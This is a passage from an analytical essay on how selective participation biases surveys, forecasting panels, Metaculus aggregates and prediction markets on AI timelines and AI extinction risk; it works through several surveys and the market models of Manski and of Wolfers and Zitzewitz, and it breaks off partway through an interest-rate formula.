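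The method doesn't detect selection that participants foresee. One participant expected digital minds researchers to give high answers because of self-selection. If everyone had correctly allowed for self-selection, their guesses would have matched the results no matter how unrepresentative the sample was.

A gap can also appear in a representative sample if people misjudge their colleagues. Caviola and Saad suggest that experts may keep quiet about short timelines for fear of seeming unprofessional, which makes everyone think such views are rarer than they are. One commenter on Bensinger's results lent this some support by admitting to having quoted unusually low probabilities for the arrival of transformative AI when talking to people who might be put off by high ones. Participants may also have thought they had noticed something their colleagues had missed.

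Such misjudgements seem common. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked language-technology researchers whether they agreed with various claims and what share of the field they thought would agree. Respondents greatly overestimated how many colleagues believed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem, and greatly underestimated support for using more insights from neighbouring disciplines.

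But this survey can't settle the matter, because few of the people it was meant to represent answered it. The researchers advertised it partly on Twitter, and 58% of respondents were from the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association. If sceptics of scaling were more likely to respond, the survey would show more agreement with them than they expected from the field.

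Bensinger's survey produced a gap in the opposite direction. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like the survey's first question. Only 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations gave that question an answer above 10%. By the same logic, this gap would suggest that worried researchers were under-represented, but Bensinger thinks it more likely that opinions had changed since the 2017 prediction, or that the prediction was wrong from the start.

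The differences between groups in the digital minds survey also cast doubt on self-selection as an explanation. Caviola and Saad suspected it most among digital minds researchers, but that group's gap was less than half as large as the AI experts' and could have been due to chance. The forecasters' gap was in the opposite direction. With groups this small, a few different participants could have changed the medians considerably.

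A comparison with a larger survey also shows little sign of bias. Caviola and Saad's participants put the median chance of digital minds at 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 65% by 2100. A survey of 582 AI researchers found medians of 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The surveys used different definitions, and the larger sample may have had its own biases, but Caviola and Saad's participants didn't give noticeably earlier dates despite their strong interest in the subject.

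### An experiment that could separate the causes

An organiser could randomly assign AI researchers from one list to receive either an invitation that names AI risk or one that mentions only AI. The two groups would start with the same mix of opinions and knowledge, so if the invitation naming the risk produced higher answers, prior study of the subject couldn't be the reason.

The answers could rise because the topic attracts worried people or because it puts off sceptics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, for example, refused to take part in the survey reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, calling the questionnaire biased.

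AI Impacts' 2023 list was long enough for such a test. At the survey's response rate, each half of the list would have produced nearly 1,400 respondents. If all of them had answered the same extinction question, the organisers would probably have detected a difference of more than about 2.5 percentage points between the two halves' mean answers.

Experiments on other subjects suggest that naming the topic can affect who answers, though only one of several found a significant effect. In that experiment, which Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues describe in *The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error*, some people received a questionnaire about birds and others received one about the design of shopping malls. Among donors to a wildlife charity, those who returned the bird questionnaire were much more likely to report having watched birds in the past year. Including $2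 with the questionnaire weakened the effect, as expected if payment attracts people who don't care about the topic.

*The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* describes a similar experiment with five topics, five populations with known links to them, and two payment conditions. Tourangeau and colleagues cite it as evidence that people respond more often to surveys on topics that interest them.

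Naming a survey's topic can change how people answer as well as who takes part. To separate the two effects, Tourangeau and colleagues first asked 3,000 members of online panels about many subjects, including gun control. A month later they invited the same people to an apparently unrelated survey and randomly varied its stated topic and sponsor.

The description made little difference to who responded, but people who believed a gun owners' association was behind the second survey expressed less support for gun control than they had a month earlier. Without the earlier answers, the researchers might have concluded that the association's name had attracted opponents of gun control. Their participants had all volunteered for survey panels and already completed one survey, so they may have been less choosy about topics than busy AI researchers would be.

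A study of AI risk could copy this design by including a question about extinction in an earlier, general survey. It would be cheaper to vary only the invitation and then show everyone the same description of the survey before the first question. The organisers could also randomly assign some respondents to read arguments about AI risk before answering, as Field did, to measure the effect of knowledge in the same study.

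None of the surveys of interested people varied the invitation in this way. Grace's informal trials of the 2022 AI Impacts invitation came closer.

Even a well-run experiment of this kind would measure only the effect of naming the risk. If worried researchers are keener to answer any survey about AI, both halves would share that bias and the comparison wouldn't reveal it. The experiment also wouldn't explain why people who work on AI risk are more worried than other researchers. To find that out, someone would have to survey students before they chose a speciality, then check years later whether those who went into AI safety had been more worried from the start.

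## Do forecasting tournaments and platforms avoid the problem?

Forecasting tournaments and platforms reward accuracy, which gives participants a reason to think carefully and report what they believe but doesn't make them representative. Views about AI can still affect who joins, who stays, which questions people answer and whose forecasts count most in the published figure.

Modest effects at each of these stages can multiply into a large one. Suppose people who think the risk is high are 1.3 times as likely as others to join a platform, 1.3 times as likely to stay active and 1.3 times as likely to choose a question about AI, and that their forecasts get 1.3 times the weight. Their influence on the result would be 1.3⁴, or about 2.9, times that of other people. Four stages could produce a threefold difference more easily than one emailed survey, where Christiano doubted that opinions could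 make some researchers three times as likely to answer.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity. They first forecast alone, then debated in teams. They could earn rewards for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy.

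The institute looked for experts at organisations working on existential risk, in university departments and in research laboratories. It also advertised, then chose the applicants with the most relevant backgrounds. Its overview, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but other accounts give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The other accounts are probably right, since the numbers of experts in each speciality add up to 80, including 32 in AI.

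| Event by 2100 | AI experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.1% |

The AI experts' estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters'. Months of discussion changed few minds, so the gap can't have arisen just because one group hadn't heard the other's arguments.

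The two groups also had different backgrounds. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. These experts may have known the subject better than most AI researchers, but the institute had recruited them partly from places where people already took the risk seriously.

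Nobody has a complete list of the people who saw the advertisements and didn't apply, so we can't fully compare participants with those who declined. People can also lose interest during a tournament this long, and a few departures can matter in a small group. If the six least worried of the 32 AI experts had left, the median would have moved up three places in the original ranking.

### A panel with an invitation list

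The institute recruited differently for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed the same people roughly every month since June 2025. It looked for experts whom policymakers might consult and drew up lists from citation counts, conference papers, company staff, think tanks and similar sources (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

| Profession under which the organisers listed people | People on the full list | Completed at least one survey | Share |
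|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

In all, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. The other 59 seem to have joined in other ways, such as through recommendations from people already invited. The organisers asked each recommender to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, a sensible precaution against recruiting like-minded friends.

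Experts receive about $167 per completed survey, with extra prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes, even though superforecasters were paid half as much. The 2023 AI Impacts survey took a median of 16 minutes, and participants completed it only once.

Superforecasters were far more willing to join than the listed experts. The organisers invited 67, and 60 (90%) took part. If the superforecasters who declined differed from those who joined by 10 points on average, their absence would bias the group's mean by only about 1 point. The same gap among the listed experts would bias their mean by about 9 points.

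Murphy and colleagues compared the experts who responded with those they had invited. The two groups had similar experience, with 50% of respondents and 56% of invitees having more than ten years in their field. But 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees, and only 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18%.

Based on these shares, people with ties to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely to join as other experts, and employees of leading laboratories were about 0.4 times as likely. The first figure matters for the argument between Christiano and lilly because such ties are probably more closely related to views on AI risk than employer or seniority. But it may overstate the difference in willingness to join. Later invitations and recommendations changed the mix of respondents. Self-identification also counted as a tie, and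 organisers could more easily discover it among people who had joined.

When Murphy and colleagues gave the underrepresented groups more weight, their main results barely changed. The first three waves mostly covered AI's progress, uses and effects, so this doesn't show that estimates of catastrophic risk would be equally stable.

### Who stayed on the panel

Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by 4% between the second and third. The 23% figure is hard to reconcile with the published counts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 expert respondents, so a 23% fall implies about 360 in the first wave, but only 339 experts completed any of the first three waves. If both counts are right, the fall was at most 18%.

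Participation also varied by profession. Among those who completed any of the first three surveys, 88% of economists answered the second wave, but only 75% of industry experts did. Industry experts were also less likely to join. They may just have been busier, but they may also have had different expectations because they saw new systems earlier.

Retention after the first wave was fairly good. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first wave and the eighth, which ran in April and May 2026. At most 399 people completed the first wave, so at least 66% of them also completed the eighth, about nine months later.

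The 264 people raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The same people answered both times, so a change in membership can't explain these rises. The estimates of people who left may still have changed by a different amount.

Retention figures can't show whether the people who left had different views from those who stayed. The organisers could check by comparing the two groups' first-wave forecasts, which would be more informative than comparing their jobs because it compares their opinions directly. They can't do this for the thousands who never joined.

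### The panel's latest estimates

In the eighth wave, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. AGI here meant a commercially available system that could outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the median respondent gave that an 80% chance.

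Without that assumption, the dates would be later. If the chance of arrival this century is 80%, and the chance that any such arrival comes by 2050 is 50%, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. On the same assumption, the experts' median date for a 75% chance was 2065, which puts the overall chance by then at 60%. The overall chance would therefore reach 50% in the late 2050s, although combining medians this way is only approximate.

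The question's outcome also depends on who remains on the panel, because AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panellists agree that it exists. A forecaster must therefore predict both what AI will be able to do and who will judge it.

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, included a question about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimates as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the experts' median for 2100 was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

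Even the estimate for rapid progress is lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, despite four years of striking advances in AI. The most likely reason is that the institute recruited different people. LEAP includes economists and policy specialists, and the institute invited most experts because of their publications or jobs rather than an interest in existential risk. Differences in wording between the two questions may also have contributed.

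The gap between experts and superforecasters has also narrowed or reversed on some questions. In the ninth wave, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while the median expert gave 62%. Superforecasters also expected AGI slightly sooner. AI experts are therefore not always more alarmed than good forecasters, and the large gap in 2022 was probably due in large part to which experts participated.

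### Whose forecasts count on Metaculus

Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so they can forecast the arrival of AGI and ignore everything else, whereas LEAP panellists all receive the same five or six questions in each wave. Forecasters have little prospect of being scored on a question that won't resolve for decades, so interest in the subject probably motivates them more than it would for a question about next month.

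The platform's choice of questions also matters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that Metaculus and prediction markets cover only a small range of general-interest questions and that the rules for settling them can be frustrating. Someone looking for a forecast on a less popular risk may find none, even if many users could have provided one.

To calculate its community forecast, Metaculus keeps each person's latest forecast and ranks these from oldest to newest. The forecast in position *n* gets a weight proportional to

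e^√*n*

For a yes-or-no question, the community forecast is the weighted median. For a date, it is the weighted average of the forecasters' probability curves. The weighting favours recent forecasts because they can reflect recent news, but it also gives more influence to people who regularly update their forecasts.

When 400 people have answered a question, the newest 26 forecasts hold half the total weight, and when 1,600 have answered, the newest 54 do. Quadrupling the number of forecasters therefore only about doubles the number who hold half the weight. The main AGI questions have each attracted more than a thousand forecasters, but a much smaller number largely determine the current figure.

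After a piece of news, a small group of returning forecasters can sharply change the community forecast. Suppose 400 people have given some AI milestone a 10% chance, and 30 of them return after an announcement and raise their forecasts to 40%. Those 30 now hold about 55% of the weight, so the community forecast jumps to 40%, even though the other 370 forecasts are still at 10%.

Whether 40% is a good summary depends on why the others didn't return. If they missed the news and would have agreed with the 30, the weighting corrects for their absence. But if they saw it and considered it unimportant, the weighting wrongly discounts forecasts they still believe.

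Panels of economic forecasters face the same problem. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), which uses surveys of inflation forecasters, explains that dropping someone who misses a round can make the combined forecast jump without any economic news. Keeping the person's last forecast avoids the jump but ignores whatever has happened since. Metaculus compromises by giving old forecasts less weight as new ones arrive.

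Little is known about who the forecasters are. Users don't have to give their real names or professions, and many use pseudonyms, so having many forecasters doesn't show whether they resemble AI researchers, the public or any other group. Sarma and colleagues report that, as of 2025, the forecasters expected AGI around 2030, even under definitions that require some ability in robotics. That is about 20 years earlier than LEAP's median date, but the definitions and forecasters both differ.

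### Small teams

A small team's forecast largely reflects the views of whoever joins the team. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland and colleagues work, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses human abilities within a few years. People who find that scenario far-fetched are unlikely to apply for a job there, and the team would be less likely to hire them.

In the November 2026 update, all six authors came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The update followed an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues explain that even their most bullish member had previously given only a 50% chance of such a system before 2029.

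Selection can't explain the size of this change, because the forecasters revised their own views, but it may help explain why all six reacted so strongly. They were responding to the same evidence, and people who already think AI could rapidly accelerate its own development have more reason to treat early signs of acceleration as decisive. Because the six are colleagues, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

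The forecasting group Sentinel, whose date for superhuman AI moved from 2031 to about 2028 in Croxton's report, covers a wider set of dangers, including wars and epidemics. Sentinel publishes ranges alongside its team estimates. In mid-2026, for example, it gave a 65% chance, with a range of 59% to 70%, that a model above a certain capability score would be publicly available without US export controls before 2027. Such a range shows how uncertain or divided the team is, but not what outside forecasters think.

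Teams also compete for attention with individuals, who have less to announce when a new estimate doesn't change their views. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected reactions to METR's estimate, including Christiano's warning that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. The collection has a section on sceptics, but a reader who counts published updates could still easily conclude that almost everyone has changed their views.

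### When worried forecasters change jobs

The gap between experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament may have begun with people's choice of career. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone has a stronger reason to work on preventing it than someone who thinks the chance is 0.1%, who might keep forecasting elections instead.

People who consider the risk from AI negligible rarely enter AI safety research, so the field's average risk estimate will be high. Critics of safety researchers often point this out without mentioning the opposite effect among forecasters. If the most worried forecasters leave to work on safety, the average among those who remain will be too low.

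For example, take 200 people with equal knowledge and skill, half of whom put the risk at 1% and half at 9%. Their mean is 5%. If 80 of the worried people and 20 of the others go into safety work, and the rest become general forecasters, the two professions will look like this:

| Group | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 people | 5% | 5% |
| 100 safety researchers | 7.4% | 9% |
| 100 general forecasters | 2.6% | 1% |

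One median is now nine times the other, although nobody has changed their mind and neither profession is better informed. An organiser who surveyed all the forecasters would describe forecasters without nonresponse bias, but would still underestimate the average view of the 200.

Inviting both professions helps only if the organiser combines them in the right proportions. If 90 general forecasters and 30 safety researchers took part, each group typical of its profession, the mean would be 3.8%. With the numbers reversed, it would be 6.2%. In practice, no ratio is obviously correct, because nobody knows how many people with the relevant skills chose each career or why.

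The sorting could also be weaker than this example suggests. People become superforecasters by predicting geopolitical events well, and many have other jobs and may never have considered AI safety. Money, status and job security affect career choices, and AI safety researchers and AI developers both have interests that could colour their estimates. To measure the sorting, someone would have to record people's estimates before they chose a career, and neither the 2022 tournament nor LEAP began that early.

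### Can a forecasting record settle it?

A good track record shows that a forecaster has been accurate, regardless of how they came to participate. If one group were consistently better at predicting AI, readers who want to know what will happen, rather than what experts believe, could reasonably give its forecasts more weight even if its members were unrepresentative.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's shorter-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had performed about equally well on them. The questions covered several subjects, so the two groups may not have been equally good at predicting AI.

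The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Experts had given about a 21% chance to the score AI models reached on one mathematics test, and superforecasters about 9%. Participants made their final forecasts by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

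LEAP has already produced a similar surprise. In spring 2026, its median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. METR had measured 3.1 hours by 8 May.

The AI Futures Project made the opposite error. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Todd likewise found that leaders of AI companies had expected slightly too much progress, while most other groups had expected too little. These errors might arise because enthusiasm for rapid AI progress affects who joins each group, but they could also come from the groups' methods.

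Track records therefore help in assessing timeline forecasts, where they have shown a common tendency to expect too little progress, but they help much less with forecasts of extinction. The superforecasters gave a 99.62% chance that humanity would reach 2100 without an extinction caused by AI, and the AI experts gave 97%. That outcome would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03, so even 78 years of waiting would barely distinguish between the two forecasts.

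Selecting forecasters by their track records can also introduce bias. Forecasters who expect little change often do well on geopolitical questions, because most dramatic changes don't happen by the deadline. The same habit could lead them to underestimate an unprecedented technology. Similarly, Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who predicted AI's capabilities well by extending trends have a worse record on politics and culture, which will increasingly influence what happens with AI.

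AI forecasters remove one source of selection, because a model answers any question it is given. The Forecasting Research Institute now uses several of them to estimate catastrophic risks, and Alexander reports that the best systems match or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions. It is still unknown how well that skill carries over to less traditional ones. The models also learned from text by people who chose to write about AI, so some of the same selective participation may have shaped their estimates.

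## What does a market price say when only those who disagree with it trade?

A prediction market gives people a reason to take part only if they disagree with the current price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who puts the chance at 30% would buy it for 20 cents or sell it for 40, but at 30 cents they expect to gain nothing either way. The people missing from a market are therefore those who agree with the price. When the price is 2 cents, they consider the event very unlikely, and when it is 95 cents, they are nearly sure of it.

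### The no-trade band

Trading costs keep out people who disagree only slightly. In November 2026, the market *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* on the exchange Polymarket showed an 18% chance that Anthropic would be worth between $1.75 trillion and $2 trillion after its stock market listing. A "yes" contract cost 21 cents and a "no" contract cost 85 cents. People could expect to profit from buying "yes" only if they put the chance above 21%, and from buying "no" only if they put it below 15%, so those with estimates in between had no reason to trade.

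A band of this width matters more when the price is low. For a value between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion, "yes" cost 11.1 cents and "no" cost 96.8 cents, so the band ran from 3.2% to 11.1%. If one person put the chance at 3.5% and another put it at 11%, about three times as high, neither had a reason to trade, so their disagreement would appear in a survey but not in the market. Many estimates of extinction risk lie in this same range.

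Waiting for the result is also a cost. Someone who could earn 5% a year elsewhere would pay at most 61 cents today for a certain dollar in ten years. One "yes" contract and one "no" contract together pay exactly $1, so their two buyers must put up $1 between them. If the "yes" buyer's belief is *a* and the "no" buyer's is *b*, the most they would jointly pay is

0.61 × (*a* + 1 − *b*)

This reaches $1 only if their beliefs are about 63 percentage points apart. For a one-year contract, they need to differ by only 5 points. An exchange can narrow the band by paying interest on stakes.

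### When everyone stakes a full budget

Even without trading costs, a price need not equal the average belief of the people who trade. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out the price when traders care only about their expected winnings and each has a fixed budget. Such traders bet their whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced, however small the advantage.

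Let the price of "yes" be *π*, so that "no" costs 1 − *π*, and suppose that everyone has the same budget. If a share *s* of traders believe the chance is above *π*, they spend all their money on "yes" and the rest spend theirs on "no". Every "yes" contract needs a matching "no" contract, so the two sides must buy equal numbers:

*s* / *π* = (1 − *s*) / (1 − *π*)

The only solution is *s* = *π*. The price equals the share of traders whose belief is higher than the price.

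Suppose 100 traders have $9 each and the price is 10 cents. Ten of them spend $90 on 900 "yes" contracts, and the other ninety spend $810 on 900 "no" contracts. The market balances, but we can infer only that ten people think the chance is above 10% and ninety think it is below. The mean belief could be anywhere from about 1%, if the ten believe barely more than 10% and the ninety believe 0%, to about 19%, if the ten are certain of the event and the ninety believe just under 10%.

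At a price of *π*, the mean belief can lie anywhere between *π*² and 2*π* − *π*². The range is widest at 50 cents, where it runs from 25% to 75%.

When traders have different budgets, the rule applies to dollars instead of people. It also holds if traders revise their beliefs after seeing the price, as long as nobody's belief moves past the price. For example, someone who believed 30% when the price was 10% might revise that to 20% and would still buy "yes".

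The economist Alex Tabarrok thought Manski's argument missed the point. Responding to an earlier draft in Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), he wrote that advocates of prediction markets had never claimed the price was the mean belief. They claimed that it predicted events well, perhaps better than anything else, and Manski had not shown that another method would do better. This is a good defence of markets on elections or sport, where thousands of results can confirm that prices are accurate. Human extinction has no such record, so readers can judge a market price for it only by asking whose opinions produced it.

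### When people bet more the more they disagree

Few people stake everything they own on a small advantage. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) drops the assumption that traders do this and instead gives them logarithmic utility, which means that doubling a trader's wealth adds the same amount to their satisfaction whether they start rich or poor. These traders dislike risk, so they decide how much to bet as well as which side to take.

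A trader with wealth *y* and belief *q* then buys

*y* × (*q* − *π*) / (*π* × (1 − *π*))

contracts, where a negative number means betting on "no". At a price of 10 cents, someone with $1,000 who believes 11% buys 111 contracts for about $11. Someone equally wealthy who believes 50% buys 4,444 contracts for about $444.

The market balances when all these purchases add up to zero. The denominator is the same for everyone, so the price must satisfy Σ*y*(*q* − *π*) = 0, which gives

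*π* = Σ*yq* / Σ*y*

This is the average belief, weighted by wealth. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, independently gave a similar reply to Manski and concluded that traders' attitude to risk and the spread of their beliefs both affect the price.

The two models can give very different prices when opinions are lopsided. In an earlier example, 300 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 1%, 400 at 5%, 200 at 20% and 100 at 60%. If all of them traded with equal funds, the price would be 20 cents under Manski's assumptions and 12.3 cents with logarithmic utility. Both prices are above the median researcher's estimate of 5%.

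Wolfers and Zitzewitz regard Manski's model as a worst case, and they tested it on American football. Over four seasons, about 1,320 players per game in a free online contest estimated each team's probability of winning. Prices on a real betting exchange were close to the players' mean and median estimates. Where they differed, the prices were further from 50%, whereas Manski's model predicts they would be closer.

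The match is an imperfect test because the contest players were not the traders who set the prices. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also excluded roughly 40% of players, who had often answered 0% or 100%, apparently because they thought wild guesses would help them win a prize. They report that the exclusion made little difference.

They also advise caution when prices are near $0 or $1, when beliefs are unusually spread out, or when something limits trading. A contract on AI causing extinction could easily meet all three conditions.

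### Why people near the price hardly matter

With logarithmic utility, someone who agrees with the price would have bought nothing anyway, so their absence changes nothing. People close to the price would have bought little. If people holding a share *s* of the total wealth stay out, and their average belief is *e* points from the price, then the price differs from the whole group's wealth-weighted mean by

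*s* × *e*

Suppose people with half the wealth stay out because their beliefs are within 3 points of the price. The error is at most 1.5 points, and to make it that large they would all have to be at the same edge of the band. If they are spread evenly on both sides, the error is zero. (The calculation ignores the fact that trading costs also make everyone else bet a little less.)

Markets can also correct such errors in a way that surveys can't. If the price drifts far enough from the estimates of people who stayed out, it leaves their no-trade band and they can profit by trading. A researcher who ignored a survey has no comparable reason to take part later if the published average looks wrong to them.

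This works only for people who watch the market and have money in an account. Suppose that, of the 1,000 researchers, those who put the risk at 20% or more are three times as likely as the rest to open an account, because the subject interests them. With logarithmic utility and equal wealth, the price rises from 12.3 to 20.2 cents. Many of the researchers without accounts never see that price, though they would consider it far too high.

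Wealth can have an even greater effect, since a few rich traders can outweigh many poorer ones who disagree with them. If all 1,000 researchers trade but the 100 who put the risk at 60% each have ten times as much money as the others, the price is 35 cents.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that giving wealthier traders more weight could make prices more accurate if people become wealthy by predicting well. On an exchange with many short contracts, poor forecasters lose money to good ones. But when a contract won't settle for decades, nobody loses money on it until then, so traders' stakes in it reflect how well they predicted other things or how much money they started with.

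### A contract that cannot pay its winners

Someone who buys "yes" on human extinction and is right won't be alive to collect. So a trader interested only in money would pay nothing for that contract, even if they were sure extinction was coming. Any price above zero must come from people with another reason to buy, such as wanting to make the risk visible.

The people who would profit by pushing the price down have little reason to act either. On Manifold, which uses play money called mana, Dillard created a market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100. In June 2026 it stood at 14%, with 814 traders and 4.2 million mana traded. Someone certain that humanity would survive could buy "no" for 86 mana and receive 100 at the end of the century, a return of about 0.2% a year.

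So neither side can count on a worthwhile profit. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, makes both points and concludes that these markets "trade more like opinion polls". A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a list of such questions, likewise calls them "mana-weighted polls". These polls include only people who enjoy betting on Manifold and weight their views by how much mana they spend.

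The two obstacles push the price in opposite directions. Believers who can't collect their winnings buy too little "yes", which makes the price too low, and sceptics who don't want to wait for theirs buy too little "no", which makes it too high. Nobody can tell from the price which effect is larger.

Some traders have tried to design a contract that can pay survivors. In Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100*, the creator promises to poll philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and superintelligences in 2100. The poll will ask what probability people should have given in 2023 to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. The market stood at 38%, but people had traded only 388 mana on it, less than the 1,000 mana that Manifold offered to new users. Respondents will also know that humanity survived, which could make them think the risk had been small.

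### Contracts on an announcement

Contracts on AGI's arrival can pay their winners, but someone has to decide whether AGI has arrived. Real-money exchanges have mostly avoided this problem by listing contracts that resolve based on what OpenAI says.

| Exchange and date | What has to happen | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, June 2026 | OpenAI announces by the end of 2026 that it has created AGI | about 12% |
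| Kalshi, April 2026 | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI before 2027 | 15% |
| Kalshi, April 2026 | The same, before 2028 | 26% |
| Kalshi, April 2026 | The same, before 2030 | 44% |
| Manifold, apparently late 2025 | AGI arises before 2036 | about 50% |

The Kalshi prices appear in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page from a cryptocurrency wallet that lists the exchange's contracts. Kalshi's rules name OpenAI as the source for verifying the outcome. Polymarket's rules also allow "a consensus of credible reporting", but only on whether OpenAI has made the announcement. OpenAI could announce AGI early to attract investors, or never use the word even if its systems met most definitions. If another company built AGI first, the contracts could still settle as "no".

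A price of 44% for an announcement before 2030 therefore does not imply a 44% chance of AGI by then. The Manifold question, which The Information reported, is more directly about the technology, but its traders risk only play money.

These shorter contracts do give sceptics a reason to trade. In April 2026, someone certain that OpenAI would make no announcement before 2030 could buy "no" for about 56 cents and earn roughly 17% a year, before costs. If many people with money and an account were equally certain, they should have pushed the price of "yes" well below 44 cents. This price is more informative than the price of a contract on extinction by 2100, although it concerns a less important question.

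### How thin are these markets?

By June 2026, the Polymarket contract had attracted 504 traders and $78,000 of trading, or about $155 per trader, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, a page that tracks individual trades. The latest 25 entries covered about six days and totaled roughly $276. They came from ten accounts, two of which made 14 of the entries. Over those days, the price reflected the decisions of a handful of people, most of whom bet small amounts.

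The amount is small even though prediction markets as a whole attract plenty of money. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) puts trading on Kalshi at about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its customers traded $78,000 every four or five seconds. The contracts on Anthropic's value had drawn $319,365.

Most of the money in prediction markets is bet on subjects other than AI. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) estimates that sport accounts for roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume. It found dozens of AI contracts across Kalshi and Polymarket, including $25 million of trading on which company would have the best model on a given date. It judged the AI contracts too poor in quality to help anyone make a decision.

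The same analysis covered contracts from January 2024 to March 2026. Among those that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, it found that contracts with more trading had more accurate prices. It found no statistically significant relationship for shorter contracts. Contracts on AGI usually last much longer than 90 days, so the result is a reason to distrust the thinly traded ones. However, the result is only a correlation, and heavily traded contracts may concern events that are easier to predict. Few contracts in the sample can have lasted as long as those on AGI.

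A few bad forecasts can't establish that thin markets are biased, or in which direction. In 2021, Kalshi ran weekly contracts on COVID-19 that attracted about $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders gave only a 3% chance to a high case count in Germany in late December, and it happened. But an event with a 3% chance should still happen about once in 33 tries. For distant and unlikely events, the cost of waiting is a better reason to suspect a bias. It discourages the people who would push the price down, so the price is likely to be too high unless something also discourages buyers.

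Nobody has published a profile of the people who trade AI contracts that could be compared with those of survey respondents. Many traders use pseudonyms, and the trading record shows what an account bought but not its owner's job or opinions on other subjects. Some traders are probably insiders. The Information reported that companies were rushing to stop employees from betting on confidential information, and Asterisk notes that OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets.

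Insiders make a price less representative but can make it more accurate. An OpenAI employee who knows that no announcement is planned would move the Polymarket price closer to the truth by buying "no". The same employee may have no special knowledge of whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so the benefit doesn't carry over to contracts on risk.

### What interest rates might reveal

Almost everyone with savings, a mortgage or a pension takes part in the market for borrowing and lending, and few do so because of their views on AI. Selective participation should therefore distort interest rates much less than it distorts the price of a contract with 504 traders.

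Expectations about AI could affect interest rates in two ways. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save now, since an extra dollar will matter less to them later. If they expect AI to kill them, they have less reason to save because they may never spend the money. In both cases lenders would demand a higher return. A standard approximation for the interest rate after inflation is

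*r* ≈ *δ* + *γg* + *h*

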